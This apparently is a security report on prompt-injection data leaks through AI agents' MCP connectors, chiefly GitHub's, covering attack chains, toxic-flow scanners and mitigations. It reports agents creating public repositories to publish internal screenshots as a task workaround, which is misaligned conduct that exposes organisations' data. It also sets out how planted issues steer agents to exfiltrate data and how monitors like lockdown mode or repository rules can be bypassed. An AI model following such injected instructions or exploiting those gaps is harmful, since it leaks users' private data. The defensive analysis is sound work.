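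Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of attack with a Microsoft 365 connector. They sent an email containing planted instructions and had Cursor read it with approval prompts turned off. In 3 of 10 runs, the agent used three tools from the same server to list older emails and send them to the attacker. Nine other attacks combined tools from different servers and succeeded in 33 of 90 runs. The rates are similar, but ten runs of one attack are too few to show whether attacks within one connector are easier or harder than attacks across servers.

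Attacks that chain tools from one connector may be easier to carry out. The researchers found that chains of unrelated tools tended to fail, and the least successful, which combined web scraping, work plans and a music collection, never worked. Tools from one connector usually belong together, so a request to use them in sequence looks more natural. In any case, the Microsoft 365 result shows that a session can leak data without a second server.

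The maintainers' example, `search_emails`, can return both strangers' messages and private ones, but it cannot send anything. A connector that also includes a tool for sending mail fills all three roles, so a user gets the dangerous combination by installing a single product.

Whether a connector carries the whole risk depends on its credential and settings. With a token that covers only public repositories, for example, GitHub's server gives the agent no private code. A connector carries the whole risk when its credential and settings let it fill all three roles. When it fills fewer, the risk depends on what else the session includes. Users need to know at installation if a connector will fill all three, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers note that most clients treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust.

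### A leak with no attacker

All the attacks described so far began with text written by an attacker, but private data can become public without such text. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, reported that developers at over 300 organizations had exposed more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 public GitHub repositories. Glow's researchers attribute the leak to coding agents that were trying to finish ordinary tasks.

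In the cases they investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show that a visual change worked, and reviewers needed screenshots. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request in the browser, but the agents were working from the command line, where that option was unavailable, so they put the images in a public repository. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the screenshots showed billing records for a utility company. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a standard procedure within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

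The researchers reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5 and working on a private version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that GitHub could not display images from a private repository in a pull request, and that it was allowed to add only one file to that repository. It therefore created a public repository for the two screenshots. The one-file limit may have pushed it towards this workaround, so the test is better evidence of how these leaks happen than of how often they do.

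The total may also include screenshots that agents were not responsible for publishing. About a third of the affected organizations had developers who ran gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says that agents found and used the program at several large organizations, but developers elsewhere may have chosen it themselves, and Glow does not separate the two groups. It also named none of the organizations. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports the same figures and credits them to Glow, so the article does not independently confirm them. Even if agents were responsible for only half of the images, the leak would be far larger than any of the demonstrations.

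These agents needed a private-data holder and a sink, but no source. The result was not a toxic flow as this report uses the term, because nobody had injected anything. To steal data on demand, an attacker needs the agent to read their text, which lets them choose which data leaves and where it goes. An agent can leak data by accident if it is able to publish private material and has a task that publishing would help complete.

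Defences designed for injection don't prevent accidents of this kind. Filtering out strangers' posts doesn't help when there are none, and neither does training a model to ignore planted instructions. Opus 5 published the Minesweeper screenshots, even though only 2.0% of the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against it.

The Minesweeper test also shows that an agent can create the sink itself, by making a new public repository. The agents used GitHub from the command line rather than through its MCP server, but the server can create repositories too. Someone who checks only for existing public repositories could therefore wrongly conclude that an account has no sink. The public copies can also be hard to find. In 93% of cases, Glow found images in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, so an audit of the company's own repositories would have missed them.

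### How many servers combine the roles

Zhao and colleagues also carried out what they describe as the first large-scale security census of MCP servers. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two directories and a public list. They used a language model to check the tool descriptions, one server at a time, and mark each tool that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. These categories are close to the three roles of source, private-data holder and sink. Three reviewers checked the results and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 tools that looked risky from their descriptions.

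The researchers then tested those tools in Cursor, using prompts that named the tool and, where possible, fake sensitive data. A tool kept its label only if the log showed that it had done what the label described, and most tools lost theirs.

| Roles confirmed | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| Exactly two | 17 | 7 |
| All three | 2 (0.02%) | 2 (0.15%) |

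The last row's figure of about one server in 680 filling all three roles is best read as a minimum, partly because of how the researchers chose and ran the servers. To make testing manageable, they took only servers that run directly from two common packaging systems, whereas GitHub distributes its server as a Docker image and also hosts it. About 30% of the servers in the study needed hard-to-obtain access tokens for outside services. Connectors to services with private accounts are the most likely to combine the roles and were the hardest to test.

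The count of two also conflicts with the researchers' own experiments. Their Microsoft 365 server supplied all three steps of an attack. A Gmail server supplied the source in one experiment and the sink in another, and elsewhere they give reading email as an example of access to private data, so that server fills all three roles as well. The server that offers `execute-command` makes at least three. (The published breakdown of risky servers adds up to 368 rather than 370, a much smaller discrepancy.)

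The labels seem to have missed roles in other servers too. Bright Data, which retrieves web pages, is listed with 18 sources and no sinks, although a tool that requests an address can send data in that address, as the Cursor attack showed. Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site that closely resembles GitHub, is a clearer case. The researchers marked 18 of its server's 20 tools as sources and none as private-data holders or sinks. A connector to such a site would normally be able to read private repositories and post comments, so the census probably missed the combination in one of the servers most likely to have it.

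## Which tool graphs miss a flow inside one connector

Zhao and colleagues labelled tools one at a time, so someone still has to work out whether an agent could leak data by combining the labelled tools in one session. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced a method for this, toxic flow analysis, two months after demonstrating the `pacman` leak. Some designs of this kind follow data only from one integration to the next, so they miss a leak that stays inside a single integration, but Invariant's does not have this limitation.

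### From tool descriptions to a warning

Snyk, a security company that announced its purchase of Invariant in June 2025, distributes the method in an open-source scanner called Agent Scan (formerly MCP-scan). Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) presents the method as two steps, building a graph and then searching it. Including preparation and the ranking of results, the method has five steps.

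1. The scanner reads the configuration files of the agents on a computer, connects to the MCP servers it finds there and retrieves the names and descriptions of their tools. According to Snyk, it sends these to the company's own service for analysis but does not log what the tools return in use.
2. The analysis labels each tool with the roles it could fill. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* calls the roles "untrusted content", "private data" and "public sink", which match source, private-data holder and sink. Its examples of a public sink include writing to a public repository.
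3. The analysis builds a graph of the orders in which the agent might use the tools. Each tool is a node, and an edge from one tool to another means that the agent could call them in that order, with the earlier result still in its context.
4. A search of the graph looks for toxic flows. If a sequence covers all three roles, the scanner reports a possible data leak under the code TF001. Another code, TF002, covers destructive flows, which need only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.
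5. The analysis scores the flows. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* suggests scoring them by how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be, how much the agent can reach and where the data would end up.

All this can happen before anyone attacks the agent. Invariant calls the framework a hybrid because it can also take in records of what an agent did, but the scanner works from descriptions of what the tools could do. Those descriptions can establish little more than that a path might be unsafe. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the consultancy's regular survey of technologies, says the method identifies potentially unsafe paths "for further investigation".

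### Why every tool can influence every other

In an ordinary program, a programmer decides which function receives another's output, and an analyst can read those connections in the code. An agent's tools have no fixed connections, because every result stays in the shared context. Text that `list_issues` returned can therefore influence any later call to any tool. Zhao and colleagues call this a lack of "context-tool isolation" and consider it one of two root causes of these attacks. The other is that tools have more access than the task needs.

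A graph of everything the agent could do therefore needs an edge from every tool to every other tool, and from each tool to itself, because the agent can call the same tool twice. For the GitHub server's 41 default tools, that makes 41 × 41 = 1,681 edges. Since every possible edge is present, the edges carry no information, and the result depends entirely on the labels.

A sparser graph can leave out the attack, even though it looks more informative. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws an edge only where one tool's output can supply data that the next tool needs. It first checks whether the output and input types are compatible, then uses a language model to judge whether the remaining pairs make sense. It would discard the pair `read_email` and `read_file`, since a program doesn't normally need the contents of an email to open a file. But an email containing an instruction to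 open a file connects those two tools. The issue on `pacman` also worked by giving the agent an instruction.

This pruning suits the researchers, who want to catch agents that send out too much data during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. Their graph would keep the edge from reading a private file to sending a message. Someone who used it to look for prompt injections would see how private data could leave, but not how a stranger could trigger the leak.

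*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes another design, MCP-BiFlow, which traces data through the source code of each tool in a server separately. In a server like GitHub's, it could show that one tool returns outsiders' text to the model and that another passes text from the model to a public page. Data gets from the first tool to the second through the model, outside the server's code, so tracing each tool separately cannot reveal the whole leak. Role labels based on these traces could still be better than labels based on the tools' descriptions, because the traces show what the code does with data.

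### The claim, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the claim that these analyses miss leaks inside one connector has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The nodes of the graph are connectors.
2. The analysis reports only paths between different nodes.
3. All three roles sit in one node.
4. Therefore, the analysis reports nothing.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the claim depends on whether a given analysis fits them.

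Invariant's graph does not fit premise 1, because it models sequences of tool uses and its definitions assign the roles to tools. Snyk's later account adds agents, servers and outside systems to the graph but still includes the individual tools. The scanner's demonstration also suggests that premise 1 does not fit. In the May 2026 version of its instructions, Snyk has the user set up one deliberately vulnerable server and scan it with the `--full-toxic-flows` option. That option would be pointless there if the scanner treated each server as a single node and looked only for paths between servers.

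Premise 2 is harder to judge, because Invariant's wording is inconsistent. The *Issue Code Reference* defines a toxic flow as a threat from "multiple tools (that are benign individually)" working in combination. Some readers will take "tools" to mean whole servers, as Willison did. Even if it means individual tools, the definition excludes a server with only one tool. Yet according to a note under TF001, a single tool may act as untrusted content, private data and public sink "simultaneously". The note is the better guide to what the scanner checks, because it concerns the specific warning rather than toxic flows in general.

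Other material from Snyk supports this reading. Snyk Labs' *Try Snyk’s Latest Innovations in AI Security* includes a screenshot of a scan of one server's tools, with toxic-flow warnings for a data leak and a destructive action. Snyk also writes in its longer account that the method can identify which MCP servers expose combinations of tools that can create toxic flows, and it could identify a single server only if it also reported flows within one server.

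Whether premise 3 is true depends on what the graph's nodes represent. For GitHub's server with a broad token, it is true if the nodes are connectors but false if they are tools, because the agent needs one tool to read the private file and another to publish it. For a database server with a single query tool, premise 3 is true either way, so the claim depends only on premise 2.

The claim that tool graphs miss a flow inside one connector is therefore false for toxic flow analysis as Invariant Labs documented it. The company also says the method can detect scenarios like the GitHub leak. It is describing its own product, but the statement agrees with the definitions and the one-server examples. The claim is true of an analysis that treats each connector as one node and looks only at what passes between connectors.

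Several accounts describe toxic flows as if they needed two products. Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, describes the toxic flows that Agent Scan detects as data paths that cross trust boundaries "between servers". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the GitHub leak under "Connector Chaining" and says that the attack chained a file reader and a network tool into a path "that no single tool could achieve". That is true if "tool" means a single function, but the agent in the `pacman` demonstration published the data with the GitHub server's own pull-request tool.

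In Snyk's GitHub example, an attacker uses an issue to tell the agent to collect configuration files and send them to an outside address through a separate web-request tool. This adds to the confusion, because a reader could easily conclude that GitHub's server is safe without that tool.

### What Snyk documents now

The note about single tools remained at least until version 0.4 of the scanner, since the same page lists problems with agent skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load), which Snyk added in that version. By May 2026 the codes had changed. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a hands-on review of version 0.5.4, lists toxic flows as W015 to W020, although the reviewer had no Snyk access token and so could not run the analysis.

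TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a directory entry that reproduces the scanner's introductory page, mentions toxic flows only as a capability of version 0.5, which Snyk plans to retire. From version 0.6, the scanner replaces the issue codes with "scored risk indicators" for threats such as exposure to untrusted or private data.

Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the current documentation for its enterprise platform, explains these scores. Each server gets separate scores from 0 to 1,000 for untrusted content, private data, destructive capabilities and several other risks. By default, a score of 600 or more raises an issue. The page no longer has the note about single tools, and it doesn't describe a search for flows or a score for the ability to publish. The nearest category, destructive capabilities, covers changing shared infrastructure, running system commands and moving money, so it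 may not include commenting on a public GitHub issue.

Snyk may run undocumented checks, but a writer who wants to show that the scanner recognizes a leak inside one tool has to cite the older reference and say which version it describes. Citations of Thoughtworks need the same care. In April 2026 it strongly encouraged teams to perform toxic flow analysis and use Agent Scan, but that was before the scored output, which relies on an analysis service dated July 2026.

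As documented, the new scores leave a user more likely to overlook a flow between connectors than one inside GitHub's server, which is almost the opposite of the weakness in the original claim. GitHub's server would probably score high for both private data and untrusted content (Snyk gives issue trackers as an example), and a user would see both scores on one profile. But if one connector fetches web pages and another opens private files, each profile shows only part of the danger, and the documentation doesn't describe anything that combines them.

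### Three rules applied to two servers

The effect of premise 2 is easiest to see in a small example. The rules and set-ups here are illustrations, not tests of any product.

- Rule A reports a flow only if it passes between connectors.
- Rule B reports a flow only if three different tools fill the three roles.
- Rule C reports a flow whenever each role has a tool to fill it, even if the same tool fills several roles.

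Suppose one developer connects only a reduced GitHub server with three tools. One lists public issues, one reads private files and one opens public pull requests. Each tool has one label. Another developer connects only a database server whose single query tool, similar to Supabase's `execute_sql`, has all three labels.

| Rule | GitHub server, three tools | Database server, one query tool |
|---|---|---|
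| A: only between connectors | Misses the flow | Misses the flow |
| B: three different tools | Finds the flow | Misses the flow |
| C: one tool may fill several roles | Finds the flow | Finds the flow |

Rule A can also mislead a developer who has a second connector. If the first developer adds the web-request tool from Snyk's example, Rule A reports a flow from GitHub to that tool. Removing the tool clears the warning, but the agent can still publish a private file in a pull request.

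Rule B also fails for some servers with two tools. If a developer keeps only GitHub's `issue_read` and `add_issue_comment`, the reading tool fills two roles and the commenting tool fills the third, so Rule B reports nothing. It also misses the flow in an email connector with one tool for searching messages and one for sending them. A developer who trims a connector to make it safer could therefore stop Rule B's warnings without preventing the leak.

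Suppose a server has n tools and every one has all three labels. Under Rule C, any tool can be the source, the private-data holder or the sink, and the same tool can fill more than one role, so there are n³ possible assignments. Under Rule B, each role needs a different tool, so there are n(n − 1)(n − 2).

| Tools with all three labels | Assignments under Rule C | Assignments under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
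| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 720 |

Rule B misses every flow in connectors with only one or two such tools. These are the smallest connectors, which a reviewer might assume are the safest. When there are three or more such tools, both rules raise an alarm, and the number of assignments behind it doesn't affect whether a leak is possible.

When tools have different labels, Rule B works only if the analysis can assign the three roles to three different tools. By Hall's theorem, a result about matching in combinatorics, this requires at least one tool for each role, at least two tools that can fill one or the other of any two roles, and at least three labeled tools in total. The pair `issue_read` and `add_issue_comment` meets only the first condition, because it has just two tools and only `issue_read` can be a source or a private-data holder.

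### One check instead of two trillion

Checking an agent's full set of tools is enough to find out whether a leak is possible, although Invariant Labs argue that securing the agent requires considering every possible combination of them. The GitHub server's 41 default tools have 2⁴¹ combinations, or about 2.2 trillion.

Under Rule C, a flow needs at most three tools, which between them fill the three roles. Adding another tool to the session never removes a flow, because the existing tools keep their labels and the agent can still call them in any order. Any flow in a combination of tools is therefore also in the full set, so the analysis can go through the full list once and check whether each of the three labels occurs.

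This reasoning is about which flows are possible. An extra tool might make an attack less likely to succeed, for instance by giving the model more to choose from, but it does not make the attack impossible. A mechanism that blocks calls, such as an approval prompt, can make it impossible, but that is a restriction on the agent, not another tool. Combinations of tools become useful for deciding which ones to switch off.

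For the same reason, a list of all flows would be long and repetitive. Of the 41 default tools, 16 create or change something and 25 only read. If every reading tool counted as both a source and a private-data holder, and every writing tool as a sink, Rule C would find 25 × 25 × 16 = 10,000 assignments. Accurate labels would give fewer, but nearly all would repeat that this connector fills all three roles. According to Snyk, the older scanner kept its warnings short by showing only the top three tools that could take part in a flow, unless the user asked for all of them.

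The answer depends only on the labels, so a wrong label can reverse it. For example, Rule C would report nothing for Gitee's server if it used the labels from Zhao and colleagues' census, which probably missed the server's private-data holders and sinks. An analyst who suspects a missed leak should therefore check the labels before looking for a fault in the graph.

The list of tools also has to be complete. In the attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket, the editor's built-in tools supplied the private data and the sink, so a scan of MCP tools alone would have missed both. Snyk also points out in its longer account that the model's reply is a sink if the person talking to the agent is untrusted. For example, a customer-service chatbot whose only tool looks up private records could leak them in its answers. An analysis that labels only tools would find the private data but miss the source,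 which is the customer's message, and the sink, which is the reply.

### Two sessions with the same graph

Even with correct labels and a complete list, Rule C gives the same result for a harmless session and a leak if both use the same tools. In another example, a developer twice asks an agent to deal with an issue on `pacman`, and the agent makes the same three calls each time.

| Call | Harmless session | Leak |
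|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` on `pacman` | Returns a request that the maintainer wrote | Returns a request that a stranger wrote |
| `get_file_contents` | Reads a file in another public repository | Reads a file in a private repository |
| `create_pull_request` on `pacman` | Publishes text that was already public | Publishes private text |

The sessions have the same tools, labels, edges and path through the graph. They differ in who wrote the issue and which repository is named in the call to `get_file_contents`, but a graph whose nodes are tools contains neither fact.

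With a token that covers private repositories, Rule C's warning is correct in both cases, because an agent that can do one of these things can also do the other. But every installation with the same tools and labels gets the same warning. If 500 developers in a company connect GitHub's server, the security team receives 500 identical warnings, whether each developer handles customer data or only public code. The warning helps someone decide whether to install the connector, but it cannot identify which session needs to be stopped.

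The warning is a false alarm for a developer whose token covers only public repositories, but a scanner that works from tool descriptions is unlikely to detect that. According to Snyk's current documentation, the company assesses a local server by matching it against a catalogue, without starting it, so the assessment is probably the same for a narrow token and a broad one. The scoring factors in Snyk's longer account, such as how much the agent can reach, would distinguish the two cases only if the analysis included each token's permissions.

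A session can also differ from the leak in only one respect. A stranger's issue might persuade the agent to copy public text, which would be an unwanted edit but not a leak. Or a maintainer might ask the agent to publish a private file that the company has decided to release. That moves private text to a public page, but with permission, so identifying a leak requires knowing what the user wanted in addition to the author and the repository.

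Lin and colleagues include the user's wishes in their definition. They do not treat sending data to a third party as a violation in itself, and define the over-exposed data as:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

Here D_total is everything the agent retrieved from the user's data, and D_trans is the part it sent to the third party. D_int is what the user explicitly meant to send, and D_nec is whatever else the task required. The backslash means "except", so the agent has exposed too much if it sent anything other than what the user intended or the task required.

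In the `pacman` leak, the salary and the name of the private repository would remain, because the user never asked to publish them. But the user had asked the agent to address the issues, and the planted issue contained a request for more about the author, so someone could argue that the task required personal details. AgentRaft decides this by a vote among several language models, and a well-written issue might sway the vote towards that view.

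The researchers tested five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 2,370 paths from private data to an outside recipient. The agents followed 2,337 of these paths as intended. In 759 of those cases, or 32.5%, they sent out more than the user intended or the task required. In the other 1,578, they read private data and sent something to a third party without over-exposing anything, so the existence of a path is a poor predictor of a leak on any particular run. The tasks were ordinary and contained no planted instructions, so these figures don't measure how often an injection would work.

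A more detailed graph could split each tool by the kind of repository it acts on. Reading a public file and reading a private one would then be separate nodes, and the two `pacman` sessions would follow different paths. But an agent with a broad token can reach both nodes, so a scan run before the session would still give the same warning. The extra detail helps when the token is narrow, because the private node disappears, or when a monitor checks the agent's calls as they happen.

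*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) adds information of this kind to the analysis of agents' source code, including where data came from, which trust boundaries it crosses and what privileges the program has. This works best when the code alone shows whether a flow is possible. In one of its examples, the program overwrites an incoming value with a constant, so the agent's input no longer affects the operation. If a connector fixed the repository's name this way, its code would show that it can't reach other repositories. But with GitHub's tools, the model chooses the name during the session, so the source code contains no fixed name to inspect.

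To separate the two sessions, a check has to run while the agent is working and track where each piece of text came from. In sample code from Microsoft, for example, a tool that posts public comments will not run once private text has entered the context.

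## Taking one role away from the connector

A developer can also prevent theft by setting up the connector so that it never fills all three roles, which doesn't require tracking data through each session. If one role is reliably missing, an attacker can't get private data even if the model obeys the attacker's instructions.

Making a role harder to use is not enough, because the attacker needs only one hostile issue to get through. The removed role also has to stay unavailable for the whole session, but another tool can easily supply it.

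Which role is removed also affects other kinds of harm. An agent with no access to private data can still follow a planted instruction to delete files, and one that never reads strangers' text can still publish private screenshots by accident, as the agents in Glow's investigation did. Removing the writing tools prevents both harms through that connector, but the agent can then only read and advise.

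According to GitHub's documentation for version 1.4.0, the user has to enable the stronger controls, read-only mode and lockdown mode (the filter for outsiders' posts). Two protections are on by default, the cleaning of incoming text and a scan for passwords and keys, but neither removes a role. GitHub's page on toolsets lists three default groups of tools, while its *Server Configuration Guide* lists five. The difference hardly matters here because the two extra groups contain only four tools, all for reading.

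### Private data: a narrower token

A fine-grained token takes away the connector's access to private data if it covers no private repositories. When creating one, the user chooses a single resource owner (a personal account or an organization) and then the repositories the token can access. GitHub advises choosing only the repositories the work needs.

Restricting a fine-grained token's permissions does not shorten the agent's list of tools. The server hides tools only when the user has a classic token (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, it shows them all and leaves GitHub's API to enforce the permissions. An agent that obeys a planted request for a private file can therefore still call `get_file_contents`, but it receives an error if the token doesn't cover that file.

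A token limited to `pacman` would have prevented the May 2025 leak, but the agent could still have damaged `pacman`. The default tools include `merge_pull_request`, so if the token had write access, a stranger could open a pull request containing malicious code and plant an instruction for the agent to merge it.

Developers can instead keep private repositories on the token and withhold write permission, but this does not reliably stop an agent from publishing. In the forum thread *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, users report that a token with read-only access to issues could still open new ones in an organization's public repositories. One of them attributes this to GitHub's policy that anyone may open an issue on a public project. A developer could give an agent such a token for one private and one public repository, believe that the agent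 cannot publish anything, and still lose private data through a new issue.

Fine-grained tokens also rule out some ordinary work. GitHub says they do not yet support outside collaborators, contributors to other people's projects, or members of several organizations. They also do not work with GitHub's package registry or with project boards that belong to a personal account. GitHub plans to close these gaps. Until then, the people affected have to use a classic token, which they can restrict to public repositories but not to selected private ones.

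By default, GitHub connects its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, to the MCP server with a token that has read-only access to the current repository. The agent uses its tools without asking for approval, so nobody would be there to refuse a suspicious request. An administrator can substitute a broader token, but doing so may give the connector back its role as a holder of private data.

### Two instances in one conversation

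GitHub recommends using different tokens for different projects. A developer can follow this advice by adding the server to the AI application twice, once with a token for public repositories and once with a token for private ones. The table shows the roles of each instance, assuming the second token cannot create repositories or gists.

| Set-up | Source | Private-data holder | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
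| Public instance alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Private instance alone | Yes, since its token can still read public repositories | Yes | No |
| Both in one session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither instance can leak private data to a stranger on its own. But in one session they share a context, so the agent can read a planted issue through the public instance, open a private file through the other, and publish its contents through the public instance.

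Splitting the connector may even make the leak harder for GitHub to stop, because the private read and the public write arrive through separate connections with different tokens. An analysis that reports only flows between connectors could now detect the leak, because the data passes from one connector to the other.

Separate instances therefore work only in separate sessions. The developer has to disable one before enabling the other and start a new conversation. If the agent has already read private code, disconnecting the private instance doesn't remove that code from the context, so the public instance can still publish it. This is a small inconvenience for someone who works on an open-source library in the morning and an employer's product in the afternoon, but someone porting a fix from one to the other has to copy the text by hand.

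### The source: lockdown mode

Lockdown mode, which GitHub introduced in December 2025, withholds strangers' text from the model. For each item from a public repository, the server checks whether the author has push access. According to GitHub, the server returns an error if the agent requests an issue or pull request by an author without that access. If the agent requests comments or reviews, the server returns only those by trusted authors. With the mode on, the agent could not have opened the planted `pacman` issue through `issue_read`.

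It might still have seen the issue in a list. The documentation for version 1.4.0 names seven operations that lockdown mode restricts, all belonging to `issue_read` or `pull_request_read`. They do not include `list_issues`, the first call in the May 2025 sequence, or any of the search tools. They also do not include the operation that fetches a pull request's changed lines, which an outsider may have written, or `get_file_contents`, which can open the files of an unmerged pull request.

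The list may be incomplete, since an older GitHub page says lockdown covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions in general. Before relying on lockdown, a maintainer should post a harmless issue from a second account and see which tools return it.

The server lets through anything written by a person with push access, including a stranger's text that a maintainer has quoted. It also trusts certain bots. Copilot was already one of them when *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) proposed adding the account that a project's automated workflows post from. If such a workflow copied a stranger's words into a comment, the server would trust the comment.

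Lockdown mode changes nothing in private repositories. That is reasonable if the only attackers are strangers, but the connector can still read untrusted text from an employee who can post in one private repository and wants data from another, or from an outsider whose emails a company automatically copies into private issues.

GitHub's cleaning of incoming text also leaves the connector as a source of untrusted text, because visible instructions pass through. The cleaning mainly helps a maintainer who inspects an issue on the website see roughly what the model will receive.

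Lockdown mode prevents much of the work that maintainers want an agent for. GitHub's older page suggests leaving it off for sorting incoming issues, detecting spam, drafting plans from bug reports and producing public statistics, all of which require reading posts from everyone. If the mode had hidden every outsider's issue on `pacman`, the agent could have addressed only the maintainers' own. In March 2026, GitHub replaced the on-off setting with graded levels of trust in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents automatically on repositories, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026).

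### Errors in deciding whom to trust

Lockdown mode depends on the server correctly identifying who has push access, which it has had trouble doing. dsyme reported in *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens* that version 0.32.0 blocked all public content when it ran with the tokens that automated workflows use. Those tokens lacked permission to read the list of collaborators. GitHub returned an empty list instead of an error, so the server treated every author as someone without push access.

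kerobbi's fix replaced that query with one that was supposed to work with any valid token. A later test casts doubt on this. In August 2026, Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tried the mode on two issues in the server's own repository, where the tester was not a collaborator. The server withheld an outsider's issue, as it should, but also one by an apparent maintainer, because GitHub would not reveal either author's permissions to the tester's token. Two issues and one token are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the new query does not work with every token.

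These failures are inconvenient but safe, because an agent cannot follow instructions in text it never receives. They make lockdown mode unsuitable for someone who wants to read another project's issues, for example to check whether a bug in a library is already known.

NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw that affected server versions from 0.22.0 until the fix in 1.1.2. The flaw mattered only when the server ran over HTTP with lockdown mode enabled. In that setup, one running copy can serve many users, and it checked everyone's permissions with the first user's credentials. If the first user's view of a repository differed from a later user's, the server could wrongly treat an outsider's post as trusted and pass it to the later user's agent.

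GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, rates the flaw as medium, at 6 out of 10, and Docker's entry lists no known exploit. The flaw did not affect developers who ran a private copy over the usual local connection. Version 1.4.0, which fixed the flaw, had been out for nine days when NIST published its record on 26 June 2026.

The security company Aikido reports that an earlier error in the same check, fixed in version 1.0.3, could also have let malicious text through. Its entry describes no working bypass. It also lists as vulnerable versions back to 0.0.1, which predates lockdown mode, so the entry deserves less weight than the CVE record.

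Unlike the May 2025 leak, CVE-2026-48529 was an ordinary bug in GitHub's code, and GitHub fixed it with an update. Lockdown mode does protect users, but it also adds a check that the server can perform incorrectly.

### The sink: read-only mode

Read-only mode removes every tool that changes something on GitHub, including 16 of the 41 default tools. It overrides all other settings, so these tools stay off even if the user requests one by name. With this mode on, the agent in the May 2025 demonstration could still have read the planted issue and the private files, but the server would have given it no tool to open the pull request.

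The session's context can still contain both private data and a stranger's instructions, so the protection works only if no other tool can send data out. A web-fetch tool can do this, and so can the command line that Glow's agents used, which a setting on the MCP server does not control. The user can also complete the attack by pasting the agent's draft into a public README without reading it closely.

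About 17% of users enable read-only mode, according to the March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers. This suggests that most people who connect an agent to GitHub want it to write something. Some of the other 83% may limit their exposure with narrow tokens or a hand-picked set of tools.

### Choosing individual tools

Since December 2025, users have also been able to select or exclude individual tools, but exclusion is easy to get wrong. For example, GitHub's configuration guide turns on the pull-request tools except `create_pull_request` and `merge_pull_request`, and describes the result as "read and review tools only". The remaining tools can still submit a review, reply to a comment and rewrite a pull request's description, and on a public project anyone can read the result. This configuration removes the tool used to publish the salary in May 2025, but the connector can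 still publish private data in these other ways.

Judging by their arguments, 13 of the 16 default writing tools accept free text that can end up on a public page. Some of them do not look like publishing tools, but a salary could be included in the branch name passed to `create_branch` or in the message passed to `delete_file` to explain the deletion.

Naming the permitted tools is safer because anything the user forgets stays off, including tools that GitHub adds later. GitHub also found that loading only three to ten of the most used tools takes up roughly 60–90% less of the model's context than loading the default set, so users have a reason to choose a short list even if they never think about security.

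Tool selection is limited by how GitHub has divided its tools. A maintainer might want an agent to label issues without being able to write on them, but `issue_write`, the tool that applies labels, can also replace an issue's title and text. An agent that can apply labels through it therefore also has a sink.

### Secret scanning narrows the sink

The scan that GitHub introduced in August 2025 leaves the writing tools on and inspects what the agent sends through them. GitHub's current documentation says the scan is on by default for all public repositories and for private ones covered by its Advanced Security product. It applies even if the equivalent check is turned off in the repository's own settings. When the server blocks a call, it returns an explanation that the agent can use.

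The scan works because many credentials have a recognizable form, such as a fixed prefix. The salary and the relocation plan leaked in May 2025 had no such form, so the scan would have missed them. It might also miss a credential if the planted text told the agent to alter the credential first, perhaps by adding spaces between its characters.

The scan is still worth having, because a leaked access key can do more damage than a leaked salary and the check takes almost no effort from the user. Another feature with a similar name, which GitHub (2026) made generally available in May, lets a developer ask an agent to look for secrets in new code before committing it. That helps a careful developer catch a mistake, but a stranger whose instructions the agent is following has no reason to ask for the check.

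### One repository per session

Invariant proposes to leave all three roles in the connector and try to stop a session from combining them. Its monitoring software, Guardrails, checks the sequence of tool calls. The published rule compares each call that acts on a repository with every earlier one and reports a violation if the repository's owner or name differs. The first such call therefore sets the repository for the rest of the session.

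The rule relies on each repository being either public or private. In a public repository, the agent can read strangers' text and publish replies, but it normally has no private data to reveal. A private repository contains private data, but outsiders cannot plant text there or see what the agent writes. As long as the session stays within one repository, at least one role is missing.

Applied to the May 2025 sequence, the rule stops the leak at the second stage.

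| Call | Repository named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` | `pacman` | Allowed, because it is the first |
| `get_file_contents` | A private repository | Blocked, because the name differs |
| `create_pull_request` | `pacman` | If the session continues, contains nothing from the private files |

This assumes that the agent already knew the names of the private repositories. An agent that didn't could find them with `search_repositories`, which takes a search phrase instead of an owner and a repository name. Its results can include every private repository the token covers. The rule could therefore have protected the salary while the name Jupiter Star still leaked.

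Eleven of the 41 default tools can run without a repository name. Five of them search repositories, code, commits, issues and pull requests, and `search_issues` can return text from private issues. Some of the others matter little, such as the one that returns the user's own profile. Invariant's printed example abbreviates the list of tools the rule applies to, so whether the rule covers these searches depends on the full policy.

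This gap stays open if the monitor ignores searches, but forbidding them would remove a tool that agents need in large projects. Requiring every search to name the session's repository is not quite enough, because `search_code` accepts queries joined by OR, and a query could name the permitted repository in one half and a private one in the other. Checking which repositories the results came from before the model receives them would be more reliable.

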